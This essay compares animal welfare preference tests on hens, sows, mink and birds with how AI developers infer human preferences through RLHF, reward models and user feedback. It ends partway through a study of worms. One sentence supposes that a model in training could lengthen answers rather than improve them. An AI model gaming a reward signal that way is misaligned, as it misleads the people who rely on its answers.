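# What animal preference research teaches about inferring human preferences with AI

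## Inferring wants from behaviour in animals and in people

Preference research in animal welfare science tries to establish what animals want from what they do, such as which of two pens they enter, how heavy a door they will push to reach food, or how they behave after going without something for days. Researchers have run such experiments since the early 1970s, mostly on farm and laboratory animals, and have argued about what the results mean for nearly as long. AI developers now do something similar with people. They show someone two answers from a chatbot, record which one the person picks, and use many such choices to train the system towards answers that people like. Both groups study behaviour to learn about the preferences behind it. The animal researchers started decades earlier and have documented in detail how this inference goes wrong.

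### The Brambell Committee and Thorpe's buffalo

The animal work grew out of a public dispute in Britain. In her 1964 book on intensive farming, *Animal Machines*, the campaigner Ruth Harrison argued that livestock could keep growing and breeding while living in discomfort and boredom. The *Observer* newspaper serialised the book, the RSPCA, an animal charity, pressed for action, and the government appointed a committee of scientific experts under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell. According to *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society*, ministers kept the committee's brief narrow and technical to limit the risk of uncomfortable recommendations.

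*Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (Brambell, 1967) disputed a common defence of intensive farming, which held that growth, egg-laying and milk yield were the only reliable measures of welfare, so a productive animal could not be suffering. Brambell pointed out that active people often put on weight when they have to sit still for a while, and few of them would take this as a sign of contentment.

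*Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) traces the formal proposal for preference research to an appendix that W. H. Thorpe, a Cambridge ethologist (a biologist who studies animal behaviour), wrote for the committee's 1965 report. Thorpe set out an agenda that covered signs of stress and pain, thwarted motivation and the mental powers of animals. He also raised the possibility of "asking" animals which conditions they prefer, and gave an accidental example from Kenya. Early in 1964, a group of African buffalo could no longer live where they were, so people captured them, held them in pens much like cattle yards, and released them in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo went back towards human buildings and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the national parks director's office. Thorpe supposed that they preferred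 the pens to the park, which smelled of lion and leopard.

Thorpe thought the question was fair because these buffalo had lived in both places. He conceded that most farm animals have only known one, which usually rules them out. The story is weak evidence even so. The pens were familiar to the buffalo and the park was strange, so they could have gone back out of familiarity rather than a settled preference, and nobody checked whether they would still have done so after a month. The idea of letting animals choose survived, but it soon produced a result that went against the committee that had backed it. When Hughes and Black offered hens a choice of cage floors in 1973, the birds leaned towards the fine wire netting that the committee had criticised.

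### Preference, motivation, welfare and validity

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which an observer infers from choices or from what someone says. The ranking doesn't include how much more one option is wanted than the other. Fraser and Matthews contrast a preference for grapes over cherries with a preference for living in a house over living in a dungeon. A choice test, which offers an animal two or more options and records which it takes or stays with, could give the same lopsided result for both.

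Motivation is the strength of the drive to obtain or avoid something at a given moment. To measure it, an experimenter usually has to make the subject give something up, such as effort. In *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, turkeys had to push weighted doors to reach different floor coverings. The researchers recorded what share of the birds pushed the heaviest door and compared this with results from the same kind of door when it led to feed. The definition includes "at a given moment" because the result for feed depends on when the bird last ate.

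Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it, in feelings and in health. Preferences are evidence of welfare, but they don't settle it. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* notes that animals do not always choose what is best for their health, and that an animal that prefers some item does not necessarily suffer without it. Dawkins (2023), in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, gives an evolutionary reason for the harmful choices. The ancestors of dogs often hunted without success and had to compete for whatever they caught, so eating fast whenever food appeared kept them alive. When food is always available, the same appetite leads to overeating. Dawkins still wants any assessment of welfare to weigh what animals value together with their physical health, and she regards evidence of what they value as a better guide than whether their behaviour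 looks natural.

A measure is valid if it captures what its user takes it to capture. In an experiment, this means that the result reflects how the subject ranks the options rather than some quirk of the set-up. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) describes mice that had strongly preferred almond milk in earlier tests. When experimenters put almond milk at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze and apple juice at the end of the other, the mice alternated between the arms and hardly drank anything, so someone with only the maze data would have concluded that they had no preference.

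A sound experimental result can also mislead when it is applied outside the experiment. Dawkins cites a study of dairy cows that could choose between pasture and indoor housing with richer food. At a choice point after milking, the cows chose pasture 66.2% of the time. Over the whole day, however, they spent more time indoors, and the pattern shifted with the weather, the season and the hour. Both measurements are good, but a farmer deciding between a bigger barn and a bigger field needs to know that the first records choices made just after milking and the second records where the cows spent their time over the whole day.

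### How AI systems learn from human judgments

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. This gives it a great deal of information but no particular tendency to answer questions well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from an untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Anyone can see that this is a poor answer, but it would be very hard to write a rule that covers all poor answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) emerged to address problems like this, and Lambert connects the difficulty to the "often inexpressible nature" of individuals' preferences.

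The method has three steps. First, developers train the language model to follow requests. Second, they collect human judgments, usually by having a person read two responses to the same request and mark the better one. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a numerical score. Third, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them in place of the people who made the comparisons, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

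To get from "A is better than B" to a number, developers need an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that people choose A. The formula can be rearranged to give the gap between the scores as the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing A over B. If people choose A 75% of the time, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities calculated from its scores fit the choices recorded across the whole data set as closely as possible.

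Two consequences follow from the formula. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions, so a score has no meaning by itself. And if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the gaps add up to about 2.20, so the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real judgments violate the assumptions behind both consequences. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. The formula also doesn't account for who made each choice. The gap between A and B is 1.10 whether three out of four people always pick A or all four pick A three times out of four.

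Animal researchers use the same mathematics. Pfefferle and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model to mice, rhesus macaques and people. Eleven mice had access to every pair of drinks from a set of five. The fitted values, which sum to one, were 0.52 for almond milk, 0.30 for apple juice, 0.15 for water, 0.02 for dilute hydrochloric acid and 0.01 for bitter quinine. The chance that one drink beats another is the first drink's value divided by the sum of both values, so almond milk should beat apple juice about 63% of the time. These values are reward scores on another scale, since each is proportional to the exponential of a score.

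In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of turning a raw model into a usable one, alongside instruction training and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That method rewards correct answers to problems that can be checked, such as sums, so nobody has to infer what people want. Human feedback is still used for style and for subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. Some newer techniques also skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's judgments. Raheja and Pochhi describe one, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, that needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each response. These techniques save engineering effort, but they still rely on inferring people's preferences from their judgments.

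### Sparse feedback

Good comparisons take money and time to collect, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so developers also use the behaviour of ordinary users. A user may rate a single response on a scale or press a thumbs-up button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists signals that require even less effort from users: whether they continue the conversation, the tone of their next message, and whether they return the next day. Feedback is sparse when there are few signals per person or per question, or when each signal is crude. Recent data show the extent of both problems.

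*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant at Google, found that users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Follow-up messages are more plentiful but mostly uninformative. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 of them from real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Most of the messages without feedback were new requests.

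A ratio of seventeen complaints to every compliment probably does not measure user satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and suggests that satisfied users often just leave. But users who have given up leave too, and the conversation log may look the same. Developers who want a clearer signal have to choose one, which involves some guesswork. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* used heart reactions because they were available at scale, easy to read as approval, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users return. According to the paper, developers often choose signals based on "vibes" and check them afterwards. A correlation with return visits is useful to a company, but it does not show that the conversation did the user any good.

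Preference data can be crude as well as scarce. Two responses to a medical question may differ in length, accuracy, warmth and layout, and a click on one does not show which difference led the person to choose it. Animal experimenters can often reduce this problem by using few options and repeating the comparisons. A set of n options makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the five drinks that Pfefferle and colleagues gave their macaques made ten. The researchers tested every pair twice, swapping the bottles in case a monkey favoured one side. A chatbot developer may have only one comparison, from one person, on a request that no one will make again in exactly the same words.

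### What neither observer can see

Observers have to infer wants from behaviour, which requires assumptions about how wants produce behaviour. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI researchers have adopted the idea with too little scrutiny. The standard model assumes that people mostly choose the option they value most and make random errors. But people's errors are often systematic, and an observer cannot determine someone's preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how that person errs. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that choices give reliable information only about situations people have actually faced, which excludes most emergencies. Thorpe's difficulty with farm animals is the same, since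 a cow that has never left the barn has not formed a preference about the meadow.

The largest difference between the two fields is that people can talk. Writing about suffering, Brambell said that nobody can measure another person's feelings, but we judge them by analogy with our own, from how the person looks and behaves and from what they tell us. Animals can't tell us. Researchers can also check their inferences about people against ratings, which animals can't give. When Pfefferle and colleagues had people choose between pictures, they compared the resulting scores with ratings that other people had already given the same pictures. For a set with widely differing ratings, the rank correlation was 0.96.

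What people say does not directly reveal what they want either. Gabriel distinguishes what a person instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour reveals, what they would want if rational and informed, and what is in their interest. When King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, he got what he instructed but not most of the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a person may not have a ranking already formed when someone asks for it. For example, a person asked which of two condolence letters is better may be working it out for the first time.

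Even so, a person, unlike a hen in a maze, can reject the question and say what is missing from the options. Pairwise comparison loses this information because it records only which of two responses the person chose. The negative messages in *WildReward* recover a little of it, since some of them point out the error in the response. These messages also need interpreting, because some users complained when the model had correctly refused a request.

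## Choice tests and how their design shapes the answer

Anyone who runs a choice test has to decide what the options are, how the animal gets from one to another, how long it has with them, and which behaviour counts as choosing. Each of these decisions can change which option the animal appears to prefer. Pfefferle and colleagues list the usual measures of choice as how quickly the animal approaches an option, how long it spends there and how much it consumes.

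### Hens, floors and cages

Fraser and Matthews describe a very simple choice test that Hughes and Black published in 1973. Hughes and Black put a different floor in each half of a cage, let hens walk between the halves, and recorded how much time the birds spent on each. The Brambell Committee had said that hens could not grip fine hexagonal "chicken wire" well, and had recommended a heavy rectangular mesh instead. The hens slightly preferred the chicken wire, which is only mild evidence against this advice. A weak preference among the floors tested doesn't mean that any of them was good, or that a hen's feet would stay healthy after a year on it.

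In one experiment in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (Dawkins, 1977), hens could move freely between a battery cage and a larger pen for 12 hours, and they showed no preference for either. In another, hens walked through a T-shaped maze in which one turn led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run. These hens tended to choose the run.

The short trials showed a preference that the long ones did not, but the experiments also offered different options and used different measures, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. Dawkins suspected that the hens didn't find the cage and the pen different enough to care, since both were indoors and the pen differed mainly in being larger and having wood shavings on the floor. The measure may have mattered too. Nicol noted in 1986 that hens always spend some time in the cages they like less,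 perhaps because they tend to move about and check their surroundings. A maze prevents this wandering by forcing a decision, but it records only where the hen wants to spend the next five minutes.

Prior experience strongly influenced whether hens chose the cage or the run. Hens that had been living outside consistently chose the run by a wide margin. Hens from battery cages tended to choose the cage in their first trials, but a few minutes in the run were enough to overcome this tendency. A researcher who tested only battery hens and stopped after the first trials could have reported that hens prefer battery cages.

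### The same question in a different apparatus

Choice tests that seemed to measure the same thing, whether sows prefer a narrow or a wide space for farrowing (giving birth), gave opposite results. In experiments that Baxter described in 1991, four solid parallel walls in the middle of a large room formed three open-ended stalls, 550, 950 and 1,350 mm wide. The sows could farrow in any stall or elsewhere in the room, and they used the narrowest stall more often than the wider ones. Baxter concluded that sows prefer small farrowing sites. Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1992), in *Sow preference for farrowing-crate width*, arranged three crates around a central hub. Twelve sows chose between crates 450, 750 and 1,200 mm wide. Before, during and after farrowing, they preferred the widest, which was the only one they could turn round in.

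Fraser and Matthews offer two explanations. Baxter's stalls had solid sides, so a narrow one hid the sow better than a wide one. A sow could also walk straight through Baxter's stalls, whereas she had to back out of the crates. Under either explanation, the sows were choosing more than width. The first has some independent support. In *Preference by sows for a partially enclosed farrowing crate*, Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1991) found that younger sows preferred solid side panels during farrowing and for several days afterwards, while older sows that had farrowed repeatedly in open crates had no clear preference. The result of a choice test therefore depends on which sows are tested as well as on the design of the stalls.

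Baxter's result may still be useful for designing a different kind of housing. Petchey (1991), in *Spatial Preferences of farrowing sows*, used parallel walls with the same three gaps, roughly equal to a sow's width, height and length, to inform the design of walk-through nests. A preference for the narrow gap would help with that design, but it would be a poor argument for keeping sows in narrow crates that they can't walk through.

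The action an animal has to perform can also change its apparent priorities. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that hens cared more about litter on the floor than about space. To get litter, they walked into cages so small that they could hardly turn around. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, made hens work for changes to their cages and found that litter was a low priority compared with a bigger cage. Their hens had to peck a key to start a motor that enlarged the cage. Fraser and Matthews doubt that pecking is a fair test of how much hens want space, since hens naturally peck to find food and walk to reach a new area.

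Sometimes a choice test has a sound apparatus but asks too simple a question. Fraser's 1985 test of whether pigs prefer straw bedding or bare concrete gave very inconsistent results. Later work showed that the preference depends on what the pigs are doing and on the temperature. Pigs are strongly attracted to straw when they forage, but it hardly matters to them while they use a feed or water dispenser. *The effect of bedding on the behaviour and welfare of pigs* (Arey, 1993) reports that resting pigs moved to the bare floor once the temperature rose above 25°C, probably because they were close to overheating. Just before farrowing, sows want straw for a nest, and those with a straw dispenser pulled out 23 kg on average. Averaging all this into one figure could suggest that pigs are almost indifferent to straw, although they care about it a great deal at particular times.

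### Unfamiliar floors

Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1996), in *Sow Preference for Types of Flooring in Farrowing Crates*, tracked how sows' first reaction to flooring faded. They took nine sows from a building with concrete floors and gave them three crates that differed only in their floors, which were concrete, plastic-coated rods and bare metal rods. A camera took a frame every three minutes for more than two weeks. The researchers counted where the sows rested, since sows rest about 85% of the time. They also split each sow's feed between the three crates so that she had to visit every floor each day.

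In the three days before farrowing, the sows strongly preferred concrete. By the second week after farrowing, the difference between the floors was no longer statistically significant. With so few sows, this doesn't prove that the preference had disappeared, and most sows still rested mainly on concrete. They had also given birth in between, so the passage of time alone may not explain any change.

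A second experiment dealt with this by keeping each of eighteen sows on one of the three floors for a week before the test. Five of the six that came from concrete chose concrete most of the time, whereas four of the six that came from metal used metal more than the other floors before farrowing. Familiarity therefore accounted for much of the early preference. But during farrowing and just after it, all the sows that had preferred metal switched to another floor, including those used to it. The researchers suggest that metal feels cold against a newly warm and swollen udder.

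In five of the first experiment's 36 observations, a sow rested mostly in the central hub rather than on any of the three test floors. The researchers excluded these observations, which made sense for comparing floors but also removed the closest thing the sows had to a way of rejecting all three.

### Constructive replication

Fraser and Matthews recommend "constructive replication", in which an experimenter keeps the main features of a study but changes the method somewhat, to check that the result doesn't depend on one apparatus or one way of expressing a choice. Exact repetition can't check this. If someone had rebuilt Baxter's walls in another room, the sows might well have chosen the narrow stall again, which would have made everyone more confident in the wrong explanation.

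*O mouse, where art thou?* describes a case in which longer tracking agreed with short observations. Twelve mice had favoured one brand of bedding over another in two ten-minute observations. The researchers then let the same mice live for a week in connected cages with both beddings, and tracked them with implanted chips. The mice also tended to favour one side, particularly in the first round, so the researchers swapped the beddings halfway through. The mice still preferred the same brand. The researchers limit the finding to these twelve mice.

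When two methods disagree, researchers can vary one feature at a time to find which one matters. Phillips and colleagues did this in 1988 with loading ramps for pigs, varying the slope in one experiment, the lighting in another and the width in a third. The pigs had clear preferences about slope and grip and seemed indifferent to the other features. A farmer can apply this result to a ramp the pigs never saw, which would be risky if the pigs had only chosen among ramps that differed in every respect.

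### Order, length and wording in comparisons of AI responses

A developer who collects human feedback makes much the same decisions as Hughes and Black: which two responses to show, where to put them on the screen, how long to give the rater and what to ask. Developers also use language models instead of people as judges, and much of the recent measurement is of these AI judges.

People favour certain positions. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and AI agents choosing songs from a list of 48 in random order, and found a stronger position bias in the people. The effect is probably a different size when a rater compares two responses side by side, because few people read a long list to the end. For pairs, *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared an AI judge's choices with people's. The judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time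 when the response they had chosen came first, and 69.3% when it came second. Averaged over both orders, the judge picked the second response about 53% of the time. This bias is small but can decide close comparisons.

Animal researchers deal with side bias by switching the bottles or bedding between sides. AI developers can do the same by showing each pair in both orders, or by randomising the order, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did. Randomising stops either position from gaining an advantage over thousands of comparisons, but if each request gets only one comparison, some individual labels will still be wrong. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested several more elaborate corrections on language models that sort items into ordered categories. None eliminated the bias, and settings that worked well in one case didn't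 always work in another. *DIAL* (2026) removes the effects of display order from an AI judge's preferences, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to decide how much weight to give them. The human comparisons matter because a judge can be consistent about order and still disagree with people.

Length has a similarly modest effect in recent data. In *Democratic Preference Alignment*, AI judges preferred the longer response in 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. On the Bradley–Terry scale this is a gap of about 0.15, compared with 1.10 for an option that wins three times out of four. Some of the gap may reflect better content, since a longer answer can contain more useful material, and the count doesn't separate length from content or layout. It also doesn't show how human raters behave. Even a small bias could grow in training, because a model can make its answers longer much more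 easily than it can make them better. It would help to use the method that worked for the pigs' ramps, keeping the content of a response fixed and varying only its length, then only its formatting.

The wording of the question measurably affects people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) asked people to compare stretches of behaviour and varied only the question. One version steered raters towards the total reward collected in each stretch, and another towards how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. These criteria can favour different stretches. Suppose one delivery robot starts next door to its destination and arrives after a needless detour, while another starts across town and heads straight for its destination but has not arrived when the clip ends. The first collects more reward, but the second makes better decisions. A developer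 who asks only "Which is better?" leaves each rater to decide what "better" means. Training on the answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often when the question matched the criterion that the learning algorithm assumed raters were using than when the question was neutral.

Raters' labels are also more useful when raters have more information and better tools. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of data under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Notes on the type of task and the qualities to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and strong language models increased it to 3.2. But a search engine mostly helps raters find out which answer is correct, which is different from knowing what they want. The experiment also varied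 information rather than time, so it doesn't show whether a month with a chatbot would change a rater's mind, as a few minutes in the run changed the hens' choices.

Some raters may have no preference to report. An even split in an animal test can mean that the animal's choices don't reveal what it prefers, as with the mice that wanted almond milk but alternated between the arms of the maze. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about people in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They place responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which contain no information about what the person values, to genuine preferences. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Such a large effect would not occur if inconsistency were random noise that cancels out. The filtered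 verdicts aren't necessarily right, though, because people may be inconsistent when a question is hard for them or involves conflicting values, and removing these people also removes their views.

### Options the person never had

An observer can record a choice correctly and still misread it by being wrong about the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gave this problem its name in AI research and illustrates it with a robot that watches someone shop for peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper saw both, and infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

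The error comes from the formula that the robot uses. It assumes that a person with choice set C picks option c with probability

P(c | C) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r is the value of an option to the person, β is how reliably the person picks the better one, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The choice set appears only in the sum, but the whole inference depends on it. Suppose the robot starts out undecided between two theories. If the shopper likes flashy packaging, they will pick the flashy pack 75% of the time, and if they like good value, 25% of the time. After one purchase the robot is 75% sure of the flashy theory, after two it is 90% sure, and after five it is over 99% sure. But a shopper who never notices the plain pack would buy the flashy one under either theory, so the purchases are no evidence at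 all. More data only makes the robot more confident.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on small grid maps, where a simulated person showed a robot a route to a goal past patches of lava. They measured how much worse the robot did than one with a correct list of the person's possible routes. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so the errors were often harmless. They did more harm when the robot's list included a better route that the person didn't have and left out some routes that the person did have. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list included all the person's routes and some extra ones. In one example, a person with two bad routes chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list wrongly included shorter and safer routes, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys.

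They therefore suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst case rarer, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot mistakenly included a pack that the shopper hadn't seen. Similarly, an observer who wrongly believed that Dawkins's hens could also have entered a large cage with litter would conclude that they like being cramped.

Pairwise comparison avoids the strict form of this error because the developer chose both responses and knows what they were. The error can still occur if a rater reads only the opening lines. It is a bigger problem with the indirect signals that developers collect from ordinary users. Someone who leaves a conversation may have been choosing between continuing with the chatbot, using a search engine, asking a colleague or taking a lunch break, but the log doesn't show which options they were considering.

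Another weakness of pairs is that the developer decides what people can ask for. If both responses give the same cautious advice, a rater who wanted blunt advice can't express this, however many such pairs they judge. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) illustrated experimentally that standard ways of collecting preferences cannot learn certain preferences, and released a data set designed to represent more diverse ones. Another remedy is to let people turn down every option, as the sows did when they lay down in the hub, and to record that answer. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) still assumes that the system knows which options each user saw, but proposes adding a "no choice" option for cases where the system doesn't know.

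Later work has also tried to separate what people want from what they believe is possible. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people want a robot to reach the same place, but only one believes it can move through walls, so they judge its movements differently. The method still recovers their shared goal from either person's choices. However, the simulated people choose exactly as the method assumes, and real people may not. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) identifies a limit to this kind of correction. It considers people whose choices depend partly on options they can see but can't have, some of which may be missing from the data. Without some restriction on what the person might have seen, an analyst can always explain the data by supposing that they saw everything.

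More choices of the same kind won't remove this ambiguity, so the restriction has to come from somewhere else. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could look for choices that make little sense given the options it thinks the person had, then check those options with the person. The shopper could say they never saw the other peanuts.

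## When adding an option changes the preference

The robot in the peanut example went wrong because it had the wrong list of options. Even with the right list, an observer can draw the wrong conclusion. An animal may prefer A to B when those are the only options, but prefer B to A when C is also available, even if it rarely picks C. The choice test would then show the animal's preference only for the set of options tested, so a farmer who offers a different set couldn't rely on the result.

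### Luce's choice axiom

Most choice tests assume that this doesn't happen. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, traces the assumption to Luce's choice axiom, which dates from 1959. The axiom gives each option x a value v(x). The probability of choosing A from a set S is

P(A | S) = v(A) / Σ v(x)

where the sum runs over every option x in S. If the values stay the same whatever else is on offer, the ratio between the choices of any two options stays the same too. This is the constant ratio rule. Suppose an animal chooses B twice as often as A, and a new option C then takes a quarter of all choices. B should fall from 67% to 50% and A from 33% to 25%, which keeps the ratio at two to one.

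Under a weaker rule, regularity, adding an option can't raise the share of any existing option. If C's 25% share came entirely from A, B would stay at 67% and A would drop to 8%. That would break the constant ratio rule but not regularity. A rise in B's share to 70% would break both.

Bateson argues that an animal whose choices violate regularity can't be giving each option a fixed value. If its choices violate only the constant ratio rule, the animal may still have fixed values but turn them into choices in some other way. Economists and AI researchers usually discuss both conditions under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which in its strict form is the constant ratio rule.

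### Two ways to break the rule

Bateson uses a small example to show how a poor option can break a tie between two better ones. Each option has a score on two qualities, such as comfort and freedom from dust for animal bedding. One kind of animal adds up the scores, while another ranks the options on each quality, adds up the ranks and chooses the option with the lowest total.

| Option | Scores | Total score | Sum of ranks, A and B only | Sum of ranks with C |
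|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 20 | 60 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| B | 20, 40 | 60 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| C | 30, 10 | 40 | – | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Before C is added, A and B tie under both methods. Afterwards, the animal that adds scores is still indifferent between them, but the animal that adds ranks prefers A, because C has pushed B into third place on the first quality. C is worse than A on both qualities but better than B on one, which researchers call an asymmetrically dominated decoy. Ranking may still be sensible, since it takes less effort than weighing qualities against each other and usually gives the same answer.

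Decoys can change people's choices. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Luce regarded regularity as the only axiom of its kind that no data had violated. Huber, Payne and Puto then violated it by showing that a decoy could raise another option's share. Bateson describes a later study in which small, overpriced cans of a high-quality brand of baked beans shifted sales towards that brand.

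The ratio can also change when every value is fixed. Suppose an animal takes the best option half the time and otherwise chooses at random from all the options. With two options, it takes the best one 75% of the time (50% plus half of the random choices) and the other 25%, a ratio of 3:1. With three options, it takes the best one about 67% of the time (50% plus a third of the random choices) and each of the others about 17%, a ratio of 4:1. The animal's preference for the best option looks stronger, although it hasn't changed. Bateson calls this "random dilution", because the third option takes some of the random choices that had made the preference look weaker. Random dilution can't violate regularity, since the best option's share still falls.

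Shuffling the positions of the options, a standard precaution, can produce random dilution. An animal with a side bias might go left on half of its trials whatever is there. If the experimenter shuffles the positions, those trials become random choices. The bias then no longer favours any one option, but the strength of the preference still depends on how many options there are.

### What birds and bees do

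*Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) studied 16 wild rufous hummingbirds feeding from artificial flowers. A "target" flower held a small amount of strong nectar, and a "competitor" held three times as much of a weaker nectar. A third flower, the decoy, held less nectar than either. Its nectar was weaker than the target's but stronger than the competitor's. Based on how people respond to decoys, adding it should have made the birds choose the target more often.

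The decoy had the opposite effect. Before it was added, the birds chose the competitor about 1.45 times as often as the target, and afterwards about 1.9 times as often. This change broke the constant ratio rule, but the group as a whole did not break regularity, because the competitor's share still fell, from 59% to 54%. Seven individual birds did break regularity, six of them in favour of the competitor. The researchers suggest that the birds may have attended only to volume, which varied far more than concentration. The decoy resembles the target in volume, so it could have drawn most of its visits from the target. This would explain the group's result but not the birds whose visits to the competitor went up.

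Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that adding a relatively unattractive third option changed both species' preferences between the original two, and that the jays also violated regularity. The new option increased preference for the original option it resembled more, whereas the hummingbirds' decoy seems to have reduced it. So an experimenter who knows that a third option may change a preference still can't predict which original option it will favor.

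The evidence from starlings is weaker. In *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, Bateson (2002) gave eight birds a choice between food sources that all supplied four pellets on average, with no, low or high variation. Regularity held overall, but the birds' preference for their favourite source over their second favourite was stronger when all three were available. Random dilution could explain this, but Bateson didn't record which side each option was on, so the explanation can't be checked. Bateson also identified each bird's favourite from the three-option trials, so any chance excess of choices for one source in those trials would also have made the preference look stronger there.

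Training can also create an apparent decoy effect. An animal has to try options that a person could read about, and trying them may change what it needs. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) trained starlings on two good options, one with more food and one with a shorter wait, plus one of two decoys. One decoy left the birds better fed than the other. Birds trained with the leaner decoy tended to prefer the larger meal more strongly, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. When the researchers gave extra food to even out the birds' intake, they found no difference. Extra food without any decoy also changed the preference. With six birds in each group, the experiment can't rule out a small decoy effect, but it shows that a change in preference caused by hunger can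 look like one caused by a decoy.

More recent field experiments have used "phantom" decoys, which animals can detect but not obtain. In *To eat, or not to eat*, a phantom decoy made swamp wallabies more likely to investigate the available food, but it had only a weak effect on what they ate, and only in one of two trials. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, report the first such effect on the final choices of free-ranging animals. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, a study of mice, argues that such responses may be sensible reactions to signs of a missed opportunity.

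### Pools and toys for mink

For animal welfare, decoys may matter less than a more ordinary problem, which is that the value of one resource can depend on which others are available. When mink had access to seven resources, they appeared to value a pool much more than toys. Bateson points out that both may serve the same need to play, so toys could matter more to mink that have no pool. Mink without a pool might also have little use for a raised platform, since the mink tended to use it to dry off after a swim.

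These are only possibilities, because the experiment didn't test the animals without the pool. A farm that won't install pools needs to know how much the animals value toys when there is no pool, and a low ranking beside a pool doesn't show this. Bateson advises researchers to look for patterns in how animals use resources together, such as going to the platform straight after each swim, and to repeat the test with different sets of resources if they find any.

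### A worm that chooses consistently

A study of an animal with 302 neurons conflicts with these findings. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) held each worm in place where two streams of liquid met, one carrying a nutritious bacterium and the other a less nutritious one. The worm could swing its head between the streams, and the researchers used electrodes to count its swallows in each. Diluting a stream raised the "price" of its food, because each swallow brought in fewer bacteria.

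The researchers then applied a test from economics. A shopper who buys one basket when they could have afforded another shouldn't buy the second when prices change and the first costs less. A chooser with a fixed scale of value always passes this test. The worms' average choices passed it across seven combinations of prices.

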